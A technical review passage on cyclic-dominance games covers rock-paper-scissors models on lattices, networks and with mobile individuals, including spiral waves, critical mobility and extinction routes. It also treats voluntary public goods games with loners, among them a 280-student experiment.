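Non-competing strategies can also displace the others without a lattice. Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*, study May-Leonard-type rate equations for well-mixed populations. When competition is strong, three strategies follow a heteroclinic cycle, but with four, two die out and the other two form a stable pair. The starting numbers determine whether A and C or B and D survive.

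Murdie and colleagues also connected the two cases by gradually shifting the competitive pressure on one strategy from one opponent to another, and found limit cycles at some intermediate rates. Larger odd numbers of strategies still produce heteroclinic cycles, but these pass through states with several non-competing strategies instead of one. The equations include neither space nor demographic noise, but Dobramysl and colleagues also describe alliances of non-competing strategies as a general feature of lattice models with an even number of strategies.

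### Why three strategies persist in two dimensions

On a square lattice, domains of the three strategies eventually stop growing. Tainaka started simulations from three very different arrangements, and each time every strategy's share of the population approached one third. The average domain settled at 9.5 individuals and was no larger on larger lattices. About 27% of neighbouring pairs had different strategies, compared with 67% in a random mixture.

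Unlike on a ring, an invader can split a domain. If A advances irregularly into an area of B, it can cut off several patches of B, each of which may later spread into C. New domains can then form as fast as old ones disappear. Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák explain in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks* that the fronts stay irregular because each contest depends only on the two individuals involved, not on their other neighbours. For the same reason, the rotating spirals known from other models are not recognisable here.

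Each site still passes through the three strategies in turn. Distant regions do so at different times, so their oscillations cancel out in the population totals. A region that loses a strategy can regain it from its neighbours, which a well-mixed population cannot do.

He, Mobilia and Täuber (2010), in *Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Models with Inhomogeneous Reaction Rates*, tracked how the strategies' shares settled to constant values on lattices of 256 × 256 sites. Individuals in their model can also hop to neighbouring sites, but the total number is fixed and no spirals form. When two thirds of the individuals started with A, the shares oscillated with shrinking amplitude until they were nearly equal. Under the rate equations, the shares would have stayed on the same neutral cycle indefinitely.

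The oscillation was also slower than the rate equations predict, with a period of about 36 time units instead of 22. This slowing, by a factor of 1.6, is smaller than in the predator-prey lattices. The frequency hardly changed when He and colleagues drew each site's competition rate at random, keeping the same average.

The measured correlation length was about three sites, so regions of three by three sites are roughly independent of one another. A lattice of 256 × 256 sites contains about 7,300 such regions. By the estimate Antal and Droz used for predators and prey, the total should swing only about 1/85 as much as a single region.

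A small lattice has far fewer regions from which a lost strategy can return. With the same correlation length, a 10 × 10 lattice contains only about eleven regions, and a strategy can disappear from all of them at once. Szabó and colleagues found that lattices with fewer than 10 sites on each side ended with a single strategy. Larger finite lattices must eventually do so too, but the time this takes should grow exponentially with N, as it does in a well-mixed population with an attracting steady state.

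### How distant links synchronise the regions

Long-range links can synchronize the regions. Szabó and colleagues tested this on square lattices with 400 to 3,200 sites on each side. They replaced a proportion Q of the links between neighbours with permanent links between randomly chosen sites, keeping four links at every site.

With few random links, each strategy's share stayed constant at one third. When the fraction of random links, Q, exceeded 0.067 (about one in fifteen), the shares began to oscillate across the whole population. The oscillation approached the same limit cycle from different starting shares. Unlike a quasi-cycle, it does not disappear as N grows.

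A limit cycle is possible on a network even though the three-strategy replicator equation cannot have one. The equation tracks only each strategy's share of the population, but the next contests on a network also depend on which strategies are neighbours.

If strategy A is common in one region, long-range links carry it into distant regions, where it spreads wherever B is common. Those regions then reach their own peak of A sooner and synchronise with the first region. Random local events disrupt this synchrony, so a few links are not enough to maintain it.

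Szabó and colleagues also tried temporary links. With probability P, an individual's opponent in a contest came from anywhere on the lattice instead of from a neighbouring site. Global oscillation began at P = 0.020. Temporary links may be more effective than permanent ones because they can connect a site to a different one each time.

Szolnoki and Szabó, in *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, repeated the test with permanent links on other lattices, using up to ten million sites:

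| Original lattice | Neighbours per site | Proportion of random links at which global oscillation begins |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder (two connected rows) | 3 | 0.210 |
| Square | 4 | 0.067 |
| Cubic | 6 | 0.010 |

The threshold depends mainly on the number of dimensions. Honeycomb and triangular lattices, which are two-dimensional but have three and six neighbours per site, gave thresholds close to the square lattice's. It also made little difference how often two neighbours of a site were neighbours of each other. The cubic lattice's low threshold fits the argument from predator-prey models that regions can stay synchronized more easily in three dimensions than in two.

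### How strong synchronisation eliminates strategies

Synchronisation also removes a protection against extinction, because if all regions go through the same stage at once, a strategy that is rare in one region is rare everywhere.

Szabó and colleagues measure the size of the oscillation as the area the cycle encloses in the triangle of possible mixtures, divided by the area of the triangle. This ratio is 0 when the strategies' shares are constant and 1 when the cycle runs along the triangle's edges. When all links are random, Szolnoki and Szabó find a ratio of 0.75 for three neighbours per site and 0.98 for four. With six neighbours, a high enough proportion of random links makes the oscillation grow until only one strategy remains. The threshold is about 0.38 for networks made from a cubic lattice and about 0.41 for those made from a triangular one.

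These areas can be used to estimate how rare the strategies become. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the product of the three shares varies by only a few percent along the limit cycle. If the product is treated as constant, an area of 0.75 means that each strategy falls to about 3% of the population in every cycle, and an area of 0.98 means about 0.15%. A share of 0.15% is 15,000 individuals in a population of ten million but only one or two in a population of 1,000, so the limit cycle on a random network with four neighbours per site can last only in a large population.

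It is less clear why the oscillation stops growing with three or four neighbours but not with six. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports a conjecture that random fluctuations limit the oscillation's growth and have more influence when each site has fewer neighbours.

Temporary links can eliminate strategies even when each player has only four neighbours. On the square lattice, Szabó and colleagues found a limit cycle for P between 0.020 and 0.170. Above 0.170, the strategies' shares spiralled outwards until only one strategy remained. A larger population would delay this extinction only slightly, because the extinction time should grow only as log N, as it does for other steady states that repel exponentially.

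More mixing can also slow the outward spiral. The pair approximation used by Szabó and colleagues predicts that the spiral slows as P approaches 1. At P = 1 the population is well mixed, and the neutral cycles return.

Feldager, Mitarai and Ohta (2016), in *Deterministic extinction by mixing in cyclically competing species*, find a similar effect on a ring whose individuals are mixed at a finite rate. In their analysis, which applies to three or more strategies, the deterministic dynamics appear to cause extinction even without demographic noise when mixing is fast but not infinitely fast. Neutral cycles therefore require perfect mixing as well as exactly balanced wins and losses.

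The pair approximation predicts an outward spiral for every P below 1, so it fails to reproduce either the constant shares on a square lattice or the limit cycles. Szolnoki and Szabó obtained limit cycles by following the combinations of strategies on groups of four or six sites. In simulations of a random network with three neighbours per site, strategies disappear when P exceeds 0.079. The six-site approximation predicts a threshold of 0.067, and the four-site approximation predicts 0.019.

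Other networks can protect coexistence. The review by Szolnoki and colleagues describes work by Masuda and Konno in which differences in the number of links per individual helped all strategies survive. It also covers a model where a beaten individual can cut its link to the winner. As the probability of cutting increases, the outcome changes from constant shares to oscillating shares, then to the survival of a single strategy, and finally back to constant shares.

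### A travelling wave that depends on the total population

Lattices and networks follow individuals, but one can also write equations for the local share of each strategy. Griffin, Mummah and deForest (2020), in *A Finite Population Destroys a Traveling Wave in Spatial Replicator Dynamics*, do this for rock-paper-scissors on a circle. A win earns 1 + a, a loss costs 1 and a tie earns nothing. If uᵢ is the share of strategy i at position x, their equation for an infinite population is

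∂uᵢ/∂t = uᵢ((Au)ᵢ − u·Au) + D ∂²uᵢ/∂x²

The first term is the replicator equation, and the second describes diffusion at rate D. Griffin and colleagues prove that a wave of constant amplitude can travel around the circle when a is between −2 and 0. For these values of a, the shares would spiral away from the steady state without diffusion. The wave moves at speed (a + 2)√(D/(−2a)), which is 0.27 in their example with a = −0.8 and D = 1/12.

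For a finite population, they also follow the total density M:

∂M/∂t = M(u·Au) + D ∂²M/∂x²

The equation for each share gains the term (2D/M)(∂M/∂x)(∂uᵢ/∂x) because more individuals move out of crowded places than sparsely populated ones. The strategies in crowded places therefore have more influence on their surroundings.

When a is negative, losses exceed wins and the average payoff is below zero, so the total population shrinks. In the numerical example, it also becomes uneven. The travelling wave then disappears, and the shares oscillate increasingly widely.

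This result does not show that small populations lose their waves, because the additional term does not depend on the overall size of M. Multiplying M by 1,000 everywhere leaves the term unchanged, so the shares develop exactly as before. If M is the same everywhere, the term is zero, however few individuals there are. Griffin, Feng and Wu (2023), in *Spatial Dynamics of Higher Order Rock-Paper-Scissors and Generalisations*, accordingly call evenly spread populations "infinite" and unevenly spread ones "finite". Neither version includes demographic noise.

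An unevenly distributed population can preserve an oscillation. For a = 0, Griffin, Mummah and deForest start with a population concentrated in one place that spreads outwards. In the infinite version, all three shares settle at one third, but in the finite version they end up oscillating together around the whole circle. This is probably because the crowded area contributes more to the final mixture, so the shares are unequal when the differences between places disappear. Any unequal mixture then follows a neutral cycle.

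Griffin, Feng and Wu added payoffs for encounters between three individuals, keeping the average payoff at zero, and found travelling waves without a declining population. The wave then existed in both versions of the equations, but at different speeds. With five or more strategies, however, such waves again seem to require a declining population.

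## Rock-paper-scissors with moving individuals

Random links between distant sites can synchronise a lattice and eliminate strategies. Movement also mixes a population, but only gradually, because individuals have to cross the sites in between. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* introduced the standard model for studying how much individuals can move before the strategies stop coexisting.

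### Killing, birth and exchange of places

The model uses a square lattice of N sites with opposite edges joined. Each site holds one individual with strategy A, B or C, or nothing. Neighbouring sites interact in three ways:

- An individual kills a neighbour that it beats, at rate σ, and leaves the site empty.
- An individual puts a copy of itself into an empty neighbouring site, at rate μ.
- Two neighbours exchange places, or an individual moves into an empty neighbouring site, at rate e.

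Killing and birth are separate events, as in the equations of May and Leonard, so this is a spatial May-Leonard model. For a well-mixed population, the rate equation for the share a of sites with strategy A is

da/dt = a(μ(1 − a − b − c) − σc)

and rotating the letters gives the other two equations. In the steady state each strategy occupies a share μ/(3μ + σ) of the sites. If both rates equal 1, as in most of the simulations, a quarter of the sites belong to each strategy and a quarter are empty.

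This steady state is unstable. A small displacement circles it once in about 29 units of time and grows by a factor of about 38 as it does. The population then approaches a heteroclinic cycle. *Global attractors and extinction dynamics of cyclically competing species* (Rulands, Zielinski and Frey, 2013) gives an extinction time of order log N for well-mixed populations, so even a very large one would soon lose its diversity.

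### The critical mobility

An individual that exchanges places at random performs a random walk. The distance it covers grows only as the square root of time, but the area it explores grows in proportion to time. Counted in sites, this area is proportional to e per unit of time, and dividing by N turns it into a share of the whole lattice. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* therefore defines mobility as

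M = 2e/N

With e = 1, M is 0.005 on a 20 × 20 lattice and 0.00005 on a 200 × 200 lattice. Individuals behave the same way on both, but on the smaller one each explores a fraction of the lattice that is 100 times as large.

The simulations used lattices from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites, with 500 to 2,000 runs for each setting. Each run began with a random mixture of strategies and counted as an extinction if two of them had died out by time t = N. As N increased, the probability of extinction approached 0 at low mobility and 1 at high mobility. The transition became sharper on larger lattices and was centred on a critical mobility of (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. If coexistence were neutral, the extinction time would be proportional to N, and the probability would settle between 0 and 1.

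| Lattice | M when e = 1 | Compared with the critical mobility | Exchange rate e at the critical mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.005 | Above | 0.09 |
| 40 × 40 | 0.00125 | Above | 0.36 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.0002 | Below | 2.25 |
| 200 × 200 | 0.00005 | Below | 9 |

For e = 1, the smallest square lattice below the threshold has about 67 sites on each side.

The threshold also depends on the other rates. It is proportional to the birth rate μ when births are much slower than killings, and levels off when births are much faster. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey gave the example of bacteria that go through ten generations a day on a dish 10 cm wide, for which the critical mobility corresponds to about 500 square micrometres per second. *Escherichia coli* can exceed this by swimming in very soft agar.

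Comparing published thresholds requires some care because definitions of mobility differ. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008), in *Self-Organization of Mobile Populations in Cyclic Competition*, use the diffusion constant D = e/(2N), which is a quarter of M for the same exchange rate. Rulands and colleagues define D the same way but also find a threshold of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. This matches the threshold for M numerically but implies an exchange rate four times as high.

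### Why spirals form

Below the threshold, the three strategies form rotating spirals. Where areas of A, B and C meet at a point, A advances into B, B into C, and C into A, so all three boundaries turn around the point in the same direction. The outer parts of each boundary would have to travel further to complete a turn in the same time, so they fall behind and the boundary winds into a spiral arm.

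Spirals need fairly smooth boundaries, which direct replacement tends to break up. In the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model, an individual that enters an area dominated by another strategy can replace a neighbour at once, whereas in the May-Leonard model it only creates an empty site, which the surrounding majority will probably fill. Rulands and colleagues argue that this protects boundaries against roughening. Boundaries become smoother still when individuals exchange places.

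To show how the spirals emerge, Reichenbach and colleagues kept D at 10⁻⁵ and refined the lattice. With 100 × 100 sites, and hence an exchange rate of only 0.2, they saw irregular clusters. Regular spirals appeared on lattices of 300 × 300 to 500 × 500 sites, where the exchange rate was between 1.8 and 5. All three strategies coexisted in every case.

Demographic noise starts the spirals but does not determine their shape. If every place begins with exactly the steady-state mixture, equations without noise leave it unchanged, while equations with noise produce many small spirals. There is about one spiral per two square wavelengths, where a wavelength is the distance between successive arms of the same strategy. If the initial differences between places are much larger than the noise, they determine where the spirals form, and the centres of these spirals stayed in place for the roughly 1,000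 time units that Reichenbach and colleagues examined.

The wavelength and frequency were the same with and without noise. At a fixed site, the strategies alternated with an angular frequency of 0.103, a period of 61 time units. This is about twice the period of small oscillations in the rate equations. Unlike a quasi-cycle, the local oscillation doesn't need continuing noise.

### When the spirals no longer fit

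Movement enters the equations for the local shares only as diffusion. If the mobility M quadruples and all distances double, the equations stay the same. The wavelength therefore grows as √M, and the period does not depend on M.

*Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* gives a spiral wavelength of 0.21 times the side of the lattice at mobility M = 3 × 10⁻⁵. At M = 3 × 10⁻⁴ the wavelength is 0.65, and the lattice has room for only one pair of spirals, which rotate in opposite directions. The wavelength reaches about 0.8 at the critical mobility. This critical wavelength is the same for all rates of killing and birth, although the critical mobility is not.

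Geometry explains most of this value. On a lattice with joined edges, spirals come in pairs that rotate in opposite directions. Rulands and colleagues estimate that the two centres must be at least two thirds of a wavelength apart. In a stable pair, they can be at most half the side of the lattice apart, so the wavelength can be at most three quarters of the side.

At higher mobility, distant places can no longer stay at different stages of the cycle, and the lattice behaves like a well-mixed population. Slower movement helps maintain the spirals that keep different areas out of step.

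### The complex Ginzburg-Landau equation

Physicists use the complex Ginzburg-Landau equation for many systems in which neighbouring places oscillate and influence each other. For the spatial May-Leonard model it takes the form

∂z/∂t = D∇²z + (c₁ − iω)z − c₂(1 − ic₃)|z|²z

The complex number z describes the local mixture of strategies: its size is the mixture's distance from the steady state, and its angle is the stage of the cycle. The first term is diffusion, which makes neighbouring places more alike. The second term makes a small oscillation grow at rate c₁ and rotate at frequency ω. The third term stops the growth and makes the frequency depend on the size of the oscillation. The coefficients follow from the rates of killing and birth, so the equation gives formulas for the speed and wavelength of the spirals.

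The predicted speed of a front is 2√(c₁D). If killing and birth both have rate 1, this is 0.71√D, while Reichenbach and colleagues measured 0.63√D. The agreement is better when births are slow. The predicted wavelength is too long by a factor of 1.6, but dividing it by this factor gives the correct dependence on the birth rate. The error must come from the steps that lead to the simpler equation, not from noise, since the full equations without noise give the same wavelength as the simulations.

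Szczesny, Mobilia and Rucklidge (2014), in *Characterization of spiraling patterns in spatial rock-paper-scissors games*, criticise the derivation for treating the heteroclinic cycle as a limit cycle and for omitting some terms that arise when the diffusion of individuals is rewritten in terms of z. Szolnoki and colleagues add that the derivation assumes small deviations from the steady state but is then applied to large ones. It includes no estimate of the error from any of these steps.

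Szczesny and colleagues obtained a better-founded version by adding mutation. If individuals mutate into each of the other two strategies at a rate above 1/24, or about 0.042, the steady state is attracting (for killing and birth rates of 1). Just below that value, the rate equations have a small limit cycle, so the deviations really are small and the omitted terms negligible. A single number, c, then determines the pattern. They also let individuals replace their victims directly at an adjustable rate. With killing and birth rates of 1, their formula gives:

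| Rate of direct replacement | c | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | Spirals destroy each other when they collide |
| 0.6 | 1.01 | Stable spirals |
| 1.2 | 1.47 | Spiral arms break up far from the centre |
| 1.8 | 1.94 | No lasting spirals |

Simulations with a mutation rate of 0.02 showed all four patterns. They used a lattice of patches, each a small well-mixed population. The equations for local shares described the patterns well once a patch could hold about 20 individuals.

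The original model has no mutation, so it is far from the point where the version with mutation is exact. According to the table, colliding spirals should disappear when killing occurs without direct replacement, but the simulations show lasting spirals at low mutation rates. *Spirals and heteroclinic cycles in a spatially extended Rock-Paper-Scissors model* (2016) likewise describes the approach with mutation as a way to study small-amplitude spirals near the point where the steady state loses stability.

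Even lasting spirals may not be stable over long distances. Mobilia, Rucklidge and Szczesny (2016), in *The Influence of Mobility Rate on Spiral Waves in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games*, simulated killing without replacement or mutation on 512 × 512 patches. The spirals were intact at an exchange rate of 0.4, but their outer arms broke up at lower rates. Noise could not be the cause, because each patch held too many individuals. They suspect that the arms always break up at some distance from the centre, and that spirals at higher mobility appear stable only because this distance is greater than the size of the lattice.

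A lattice can also be too coarse to show spirals that the equations predict. On 64 × 64 patches, in a version with mutation and direct replacement, Mobilia and colleagues found:

| Exchange rate | Predicted wavelength, in patches | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000625 | 1 | Irregular clumps |
| 0.005625 | 3 | Irregular clumps |
| 0.64 | 32 | Spirals |
| 1.44 | 48 | Arms so large that they look like straight waves |

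The clumps appeared even though each patch could hold 1,024 individuals. So if an observed area has only a limited number of distinguishable places, the absence of spirals is weak evidence against cyclic dominance.

### Spatial extent and number of individuals

A population can be small because it occupies an area only a few wavelengths across or because it has few individuals within each wavelength. The number of sites N affects both, and the effect of increasing it depends on what stays constant.

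If the exchange rate e stays constant, adding sites enlarges the territory. The wavelength, measured in sites, does not change, so more spirals fit. In the mobility experiment, however, lattices of different sizes had the same M, which requires e to rise in proportion to N. Adding sites then amounts to dividing the same territory into smaller sites. The number of wavelengths across the lattice stays the same, but each wavelength contains more individuals, so the noise is weaker.

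The simulations at D = 10⁻⁵ show the second effect by itself. From the measured speed and frequency, the wavelength is about 0.12 times the side of the lattice, so about eight wavelengths fit across it. A square one wavelength wide contains about 150 sites on the 100 × 100 lattice and 3,700 on the 500 × 500 lattice. The smaller number blurred the spirals into irregular clusters but did not end coexistence. (The clusters on the small lattice were also larger than this wavelength suggests, because exchange at such a low rate is not quite the same as diffusion.)

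Lamouroux, Eule and colleagues (2012), in *Discriminating the effects of spatial extent and population size in cyclic competition*, separated the two effects by introducing a carrying capacity, which lets the number of individuals vary independently of the spatial extent. They confirmed that spirals stabilise coexistence, but they found a broad range between the stable and unstable cases rather than a sharp threshold. In that range, the usual test, how extinction depends on N, gave ambiguous results.

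The critical mobility of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ applies to lattices on which N is large and M is held fixed. In a real population in a given territory, stability would more likely decline gradually as mobility rises, with the outcome at intermediate mobilities depending on both the size of the territory and the number of individuals.

### Three routes to extinction on a ring

An average extinction time can conceal very different histories. Rulands, Reichenbach and Frey (2010), in *Three-fold way to extinction in populations of cyclically competing species*, followed them in one dimension, on a ring of 100 sites with up to 2,800 individuals each. Here N is the capacity of all the sites together. They found three routes:

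- **Rapid annihilation.** The first domains form in an order that makes their fronts move towards each other. The fronts collide, and strategies disappear almost immediately.
- **Near-takeover.** One strategy fills nearly the whole ring and another dies out. A few individuals remain of the strategy that beats the majority, and they slowly take over.
- **Travelling waves.** The domains line up in cyclic order and chase each other around the ring. The waves last until random movements bring two fronts together.

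Above a diffusion constant of about 8 × 10⁻⁴, only near-takeovers occurred, because one wavelength no longer fitted on the ring. The Ginzburg-Landau equation, with its wavelength corrected by the factor of 1.6, gives a threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁴. Just below the threshold, both waves and near-takeovers occurred.

Travelling waves accounted for the longest runs in populations below about N = 20,000, and near-takeovers in larger ones, because their durations grow at different rates with N. Wave fronts wander slightly less in larger populations, and the typical lifetime of the longest-lasting waves grows as (ln N)³, so increasing N from 5,000 to 20,000 lengthens it by a factor of only about 1.6. The corresponding time for near-takeovers is proportional to N.

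A superior strategy takes a long time to win because it reproduces slowly while it is rare. Suppose a single A remains among N individuals of B. The A keeps killing Bs, but the many remaining Bs nearly always fill the emptied places first. Empty places are about as rare as A itself, so the A reproduces at a rate of only about 1/N. Once it has several descendants, the takeover accelerates.

During this wait, the third strategy is already extinct. Rulands and colleagues measured the time until two strategies had died out, so the longest runs in large populations were not examples of three-way coexistence. The difference between the time to the first extinction and the time to fixation may also explain part of the disagreement over well-mixed May-Leonard populations. The first strategy should disappear after a time of order log N, but fixation can take much longer if very few individuals of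 the eventual winner remain.

### From waves to spirals in two dimensions

On a square lattice, the strategies can also survive by forming spirals. In their two-dimensional study, Rulands and colleagues used 60 × 60 sites with room for eight individuals each. They varied only the diffusion constant D and found two thresholds.

Above D = 9 × 10⁻⁴, the whole lattice oscillated between states each dominated by one strategy, as a well-mixed population would. Below this value, straight waves could cross the lattice. Below 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, spirals could also form, and at still lower values the straight waves disappeared. The two thresholds differ because straight waves need one full wavelength across the lattice, while a pair of spirals needs more room.

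The straight waves also produced a global oscillation, because the side of the lattice is seldom a whole multiple of their natural wavelength. Between the two thresholds, two of the strategies formed domains of the natural width and the third filled the remaining space. The strategies took turns occupying the larger domain, so their overall shares rose and fell. This oscillation comes from the finite size of the lattice and would occur even if demographic noise were weak.

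As the mobility D decreased, the mean time to extinction jumped when straight waves became possible, fell as their fronts moved closer together, and rose again when spirals appeared. At low mobility it was proportional to 1/D². Rulands and colleagues explain this by the number of spirals, which is proportional to 1/D. They argue that the extinction time grows as the square of this number because spirals disappear in pairs when they meet.

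Straight waves could also account for the broad intermediate range that Lamouroux and colleagues found. If the waves' lifetime also grows as (ln N)³ in two dimensions, which Rulands and colleagues expect but could not test, it will be shorter than N on very large lattices. A test at time t = N would then classify the waves as unstable on those lattices, but perhaps not on small ones.

### Movement with direct replacement

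Rulands and colleagues made the same measurements for the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model. No lasting spirals formed, but at low mobility short-lived ones kept appearing and dissolving, and each strategy's overall share stayed close to one third.

When the mobility D exceeded about 4 × 10⁻⁴, the whole lattice began to oscillate on a limit cycle. The cycle grew with mobility but did not reach the states in which a strategy is missing, and the mean extinction time still increased exponentially with N. At a mobility of about 3 × 10⁻³, the cycle reached those states, and nearly all populations lost their diversity by time t = N. At even higher mobility, the neutral cycles of the well-mixed model returned, and the probability of extinction by that time fell to about 0.8.

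Strong but incomplete mixing is therefore the worst case for coexistence, as it was with the temporary long-range links of Szabó and colleagues. Movement and long-range contact seem to have this effect because both synchronise the regions before they make the population well mixed.

In the May-Leonard model, by contrast, complete mixing does not restore neutral cycles. Even a small share of separate killing and birth makes the steady state repelling. When Rulands and colleagues combined the two models, well-mixed populations spiralled outwards even with about 90% direct replacement.

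### Does the threshold depend on how movement is scheduled?

Most simulations of this kind choose one action at a time. For example, if killing and birth each have rate 1 and exchange has rate 8, eight out of ten actions are exchanges. In *The Devil Lies in the Details for Species Coexistence Stability*, Cliff (2025) tested a different schedule in a model with five strategies, each of which beats two others. He also tested it in versions of the model from a 2022 study by Zhong and colleagues, who had removed one to four of the ten winning relations.

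Cliff reproduced their result with the usual schedule on a 200 × 200 lattice. As mobility rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the typical outcome changed from three or more surviving strategies to two or fewer. In his revised schedule, a pair of neighbouring sites can go through killing, birth and exchange in a single step, each with its own probability. Under this schedule, either three or five strategies survived in every run at every mobility he tried, depending on which relations were missing.

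Cliff attributes the difference to how the usual schedule links the rates of exchange, killing and birth. At a mobility of 10⁻³, about 98% of actions are exchanges, about 1% are killings and about 1% are births. Raising mobility therefore also makes killing and birth rarer per step. He suggests that the collapse may be an artefact of this link, and that many other published results may need to be checked.

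However, the two sets of simulations did not cover the same range of movement relative to competition. Cliff defines mobility so that e = 2MN, and the original collapse occurred at exchange rates between about 0.8 and 8. His revised simulations stopped at e = 1, with killing and birth also attempted at every step, so they barely entered the range in which the collapse would be expected. The rarity of killing and birth per step does not explain the collapse either, because slowing killing, birth and movement by the same factor only changes the unit of time.

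The revised schedule also lets an individual kill its neighbour and fill the empty site within the same step, before any other individual can use it. This is close to direct replacement, which gives different patterns and thresholds even with three strategies. Cliff's results therefore show that the choice of schedule can change which strategies survive, but they don't show that the mobility threshold is an artefact. A more direct test would keep the revised schedule, with exchange at every step, and lower the probabilities of killing and birth to about one in eighty, to reproduce the ratio of movement to competition at the top of the original range.

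## Public goods games with opting out or punishment

In rock-paper-scissors, the modeller decides which strategy beats which, but in a public goods game the modeller sets only the payoffs, which can produce a similar closed loop. Contributors and free riders alone do not form a loop, but one can arise if players may also stay out of the game or specialise in punishing others.

### Contributing, free-riding and opting out

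The game brings together a random group of, say, five players. Cooperators pay 1 into a common pool, and defectors join without paying. The organiser multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among all who joined. Loners stay out and receive a small fixed income σ. A player who joins alone also receives σ, because there is no game to play.

With r = 3 and σ = 1, the payoffs in some typical groups are:

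| Group | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Five cooperators | 2 | – |
| Four cooperators, one defector | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Five defectors | – | 0 |
| Two cooperators, three loners | 2 | – |
| One cooperator, one defector, three loners | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Among five cooperators, a player who stops contributing earns 2.4 instead of 2, so defectors displace cooperators. Once everyone defects, the pool is empty and loners do better with their income of 1. When nearly everyone is a loner, most games have only two players, and two cooperators earn 2 each, so cooperators can displace loners.

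Although a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group, defectors do not benefit even more from these small games, because cooperators receive a share of what their own payment produces. This share is 3/5 of the payment in a group of five but 3/2 in a pair, so paying in a pair raises a player's own earnings by 0.5 whatever the other player does. If half of the participants cooperate and all games are between two players, cooperators earn 1.25 on average and defectors 0.75. This reversal between the comparison within groups and the overall averages is an example of Simpson's paradox.

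The step from loners to cooperators is weaker than the other two. As Topaz points out, a single cooperator among loners finds no partner and earns the same as they do, so cooperation spreads very slowly at first.

### Neutral cycles when the factor exceeds two

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, solve the replicator equation for this game in an infinite, well-mixed population. Let G be the group size, z the share of loners and f the fraction of cooperators among the players who join. Averaging over the possible numbers of participants gives the amount by which defectors out-earn cooperators:

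F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(G−1) − (r/G)(1 − z^G)/(1 − z)

This advantage depends on how many players stay out, but not on what they earn. If everyone joins, it is 1 − r/G, which is positive as long as r is smaller than the group size G. If almost everyone stays out, nearly all games are between two players, and the advantage has the same sign as 1 − r/2. Defectors therefore always earn more than cooperators if r is at most 2. If r is larger, cooperators earn more once the share of loners exceeds a single threshold.

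The two variables change according to

df/dt = −f(1 − f)F(z)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(G−1))(σ − (r − 1)f)

Cooperators gain on defectors when loners are common, and loners increase when f falls below σ/(r − 1). Dividing both right-hand sides by f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(G−1)) changes the speed but not the path. The rate of change of f then depends only on z, and that of z only on f. As in the Lotka-Volterra equations, the system therefore has a conserved quantity, and the population follows neutral cycles.

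For r = 3, σ = 1 and groups of five, the steady state contains about 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors. If r is 2 or less, there is no such steady state. Cooperation may increase briefly, but the population always returns to loners. This rules out cycles in the two-player version, where r must be below 2 for the game to be a social dilemma.

Averaged over a cycle, all three strategies earn exactly σ, so the public good leaves nobody better off than a loner in the long run. A more productive pool lowers the average fraction of cooperators among participants, from one half at r = 3 to one third at r = 4, because fewer cooperators are needed to make joining as attractive as staying out.

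According to EvoLudo, a website with simulations of evolutionary games, the oscillations in a finite population grow until only one of the three strategies remains, as expected of neutral cycles. But the neutral cycle also depends on how players change strategy. Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, notes that under other rules the oscillations can persist, grow or die away. For example, they die away if players occasionally switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff.

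### A test with 280 students

Hauert cites an experiment by Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski as confirmation of the oscillations. In the experiment, 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14 made their decisions anonymously for 57 rounds. In each round, a computer picked six members of each group. They could take €1.25 or join the game, and those who joined could pay either €1.25 or nothing into the pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.6.

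In the first seven rounds, the screen displayed invented decisions that made one strategy look most common. The students' real decisions in round eight followed the predicted order. Most students opted out when defection had appeared most common, cooperation was the most frequent choice when opting out had appeared most common, and defection was the most frequent choice when cooperation had appeared most common. For the remaining 50 rounds, the screen showed the real decisions. When the most frequent strategy changed, the predicted successor replaced it significantly more often than the other strategy did.

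The average shares were close to the theory but did not match it exactly:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | At least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among those who joined | 38% | 43% |
| Average earnings of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Average earnings of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |

The prediction for loners is a minimum because larger cycles spend more time near the all-loner state. The experimenters suggest that defectors earned more than predicted because they were rarer than in the steady state.

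The experiment is better evidence for the order of the loop than for a neutral cycle. With six decisions per round, chance alone can change which strategy is most frequent, and 50 rounds are too few to show whether the swings would have grown or faded. The students also did more than imitate each other. In the neutral rock-paper-scissors model, a population of 14 would lose a strategy after about nine generations, but each student made about 21 decisions in the last 50 rounds. They could always choose a strategy that nobody else was using, which prevents fixation in the same way as mutation.

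### The voluntary game on a lattice

Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, placed the players on square lattices with 400 to 2,000 sites on each side. Each player's payoff comes from one game with its four nearest neighbours. A randomly chosen player then compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

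1/(1 + exp((own payoff − neighbour's payoff + 0.1)/0.1))

The 0.1 in the numerator is a cost of changing strategy, and the 0.1 in the denominator sets how often players make mistakes. The probability that a player copies a neighbour is 98% if the neighbour earns 0.5 more, 27% if both earn the same, and 0.2% if the neighbour earns 0.5 less.

For σ = 1, the outcome depends on r as follows:

| Factor r | Surviving strategies |
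|---|---|
| Below 2 | Loners |
| 2 to 4.60 | Cooperators, defectors and loners |
| Above 4.60 | Cooperators and defectors |

Without loners, cooperators survive only if r exceeds 4.53, when they can protect each other by forming clusters. The option to stay out lowers this threshold to 2. Where all three strategies coexist, defectors invade areas of cooperators, loners replace the defectors, and cooperators then replace the loners. Waves of all three cross the lattice, but their overall shares settle to constant values apart from random fluctuations.

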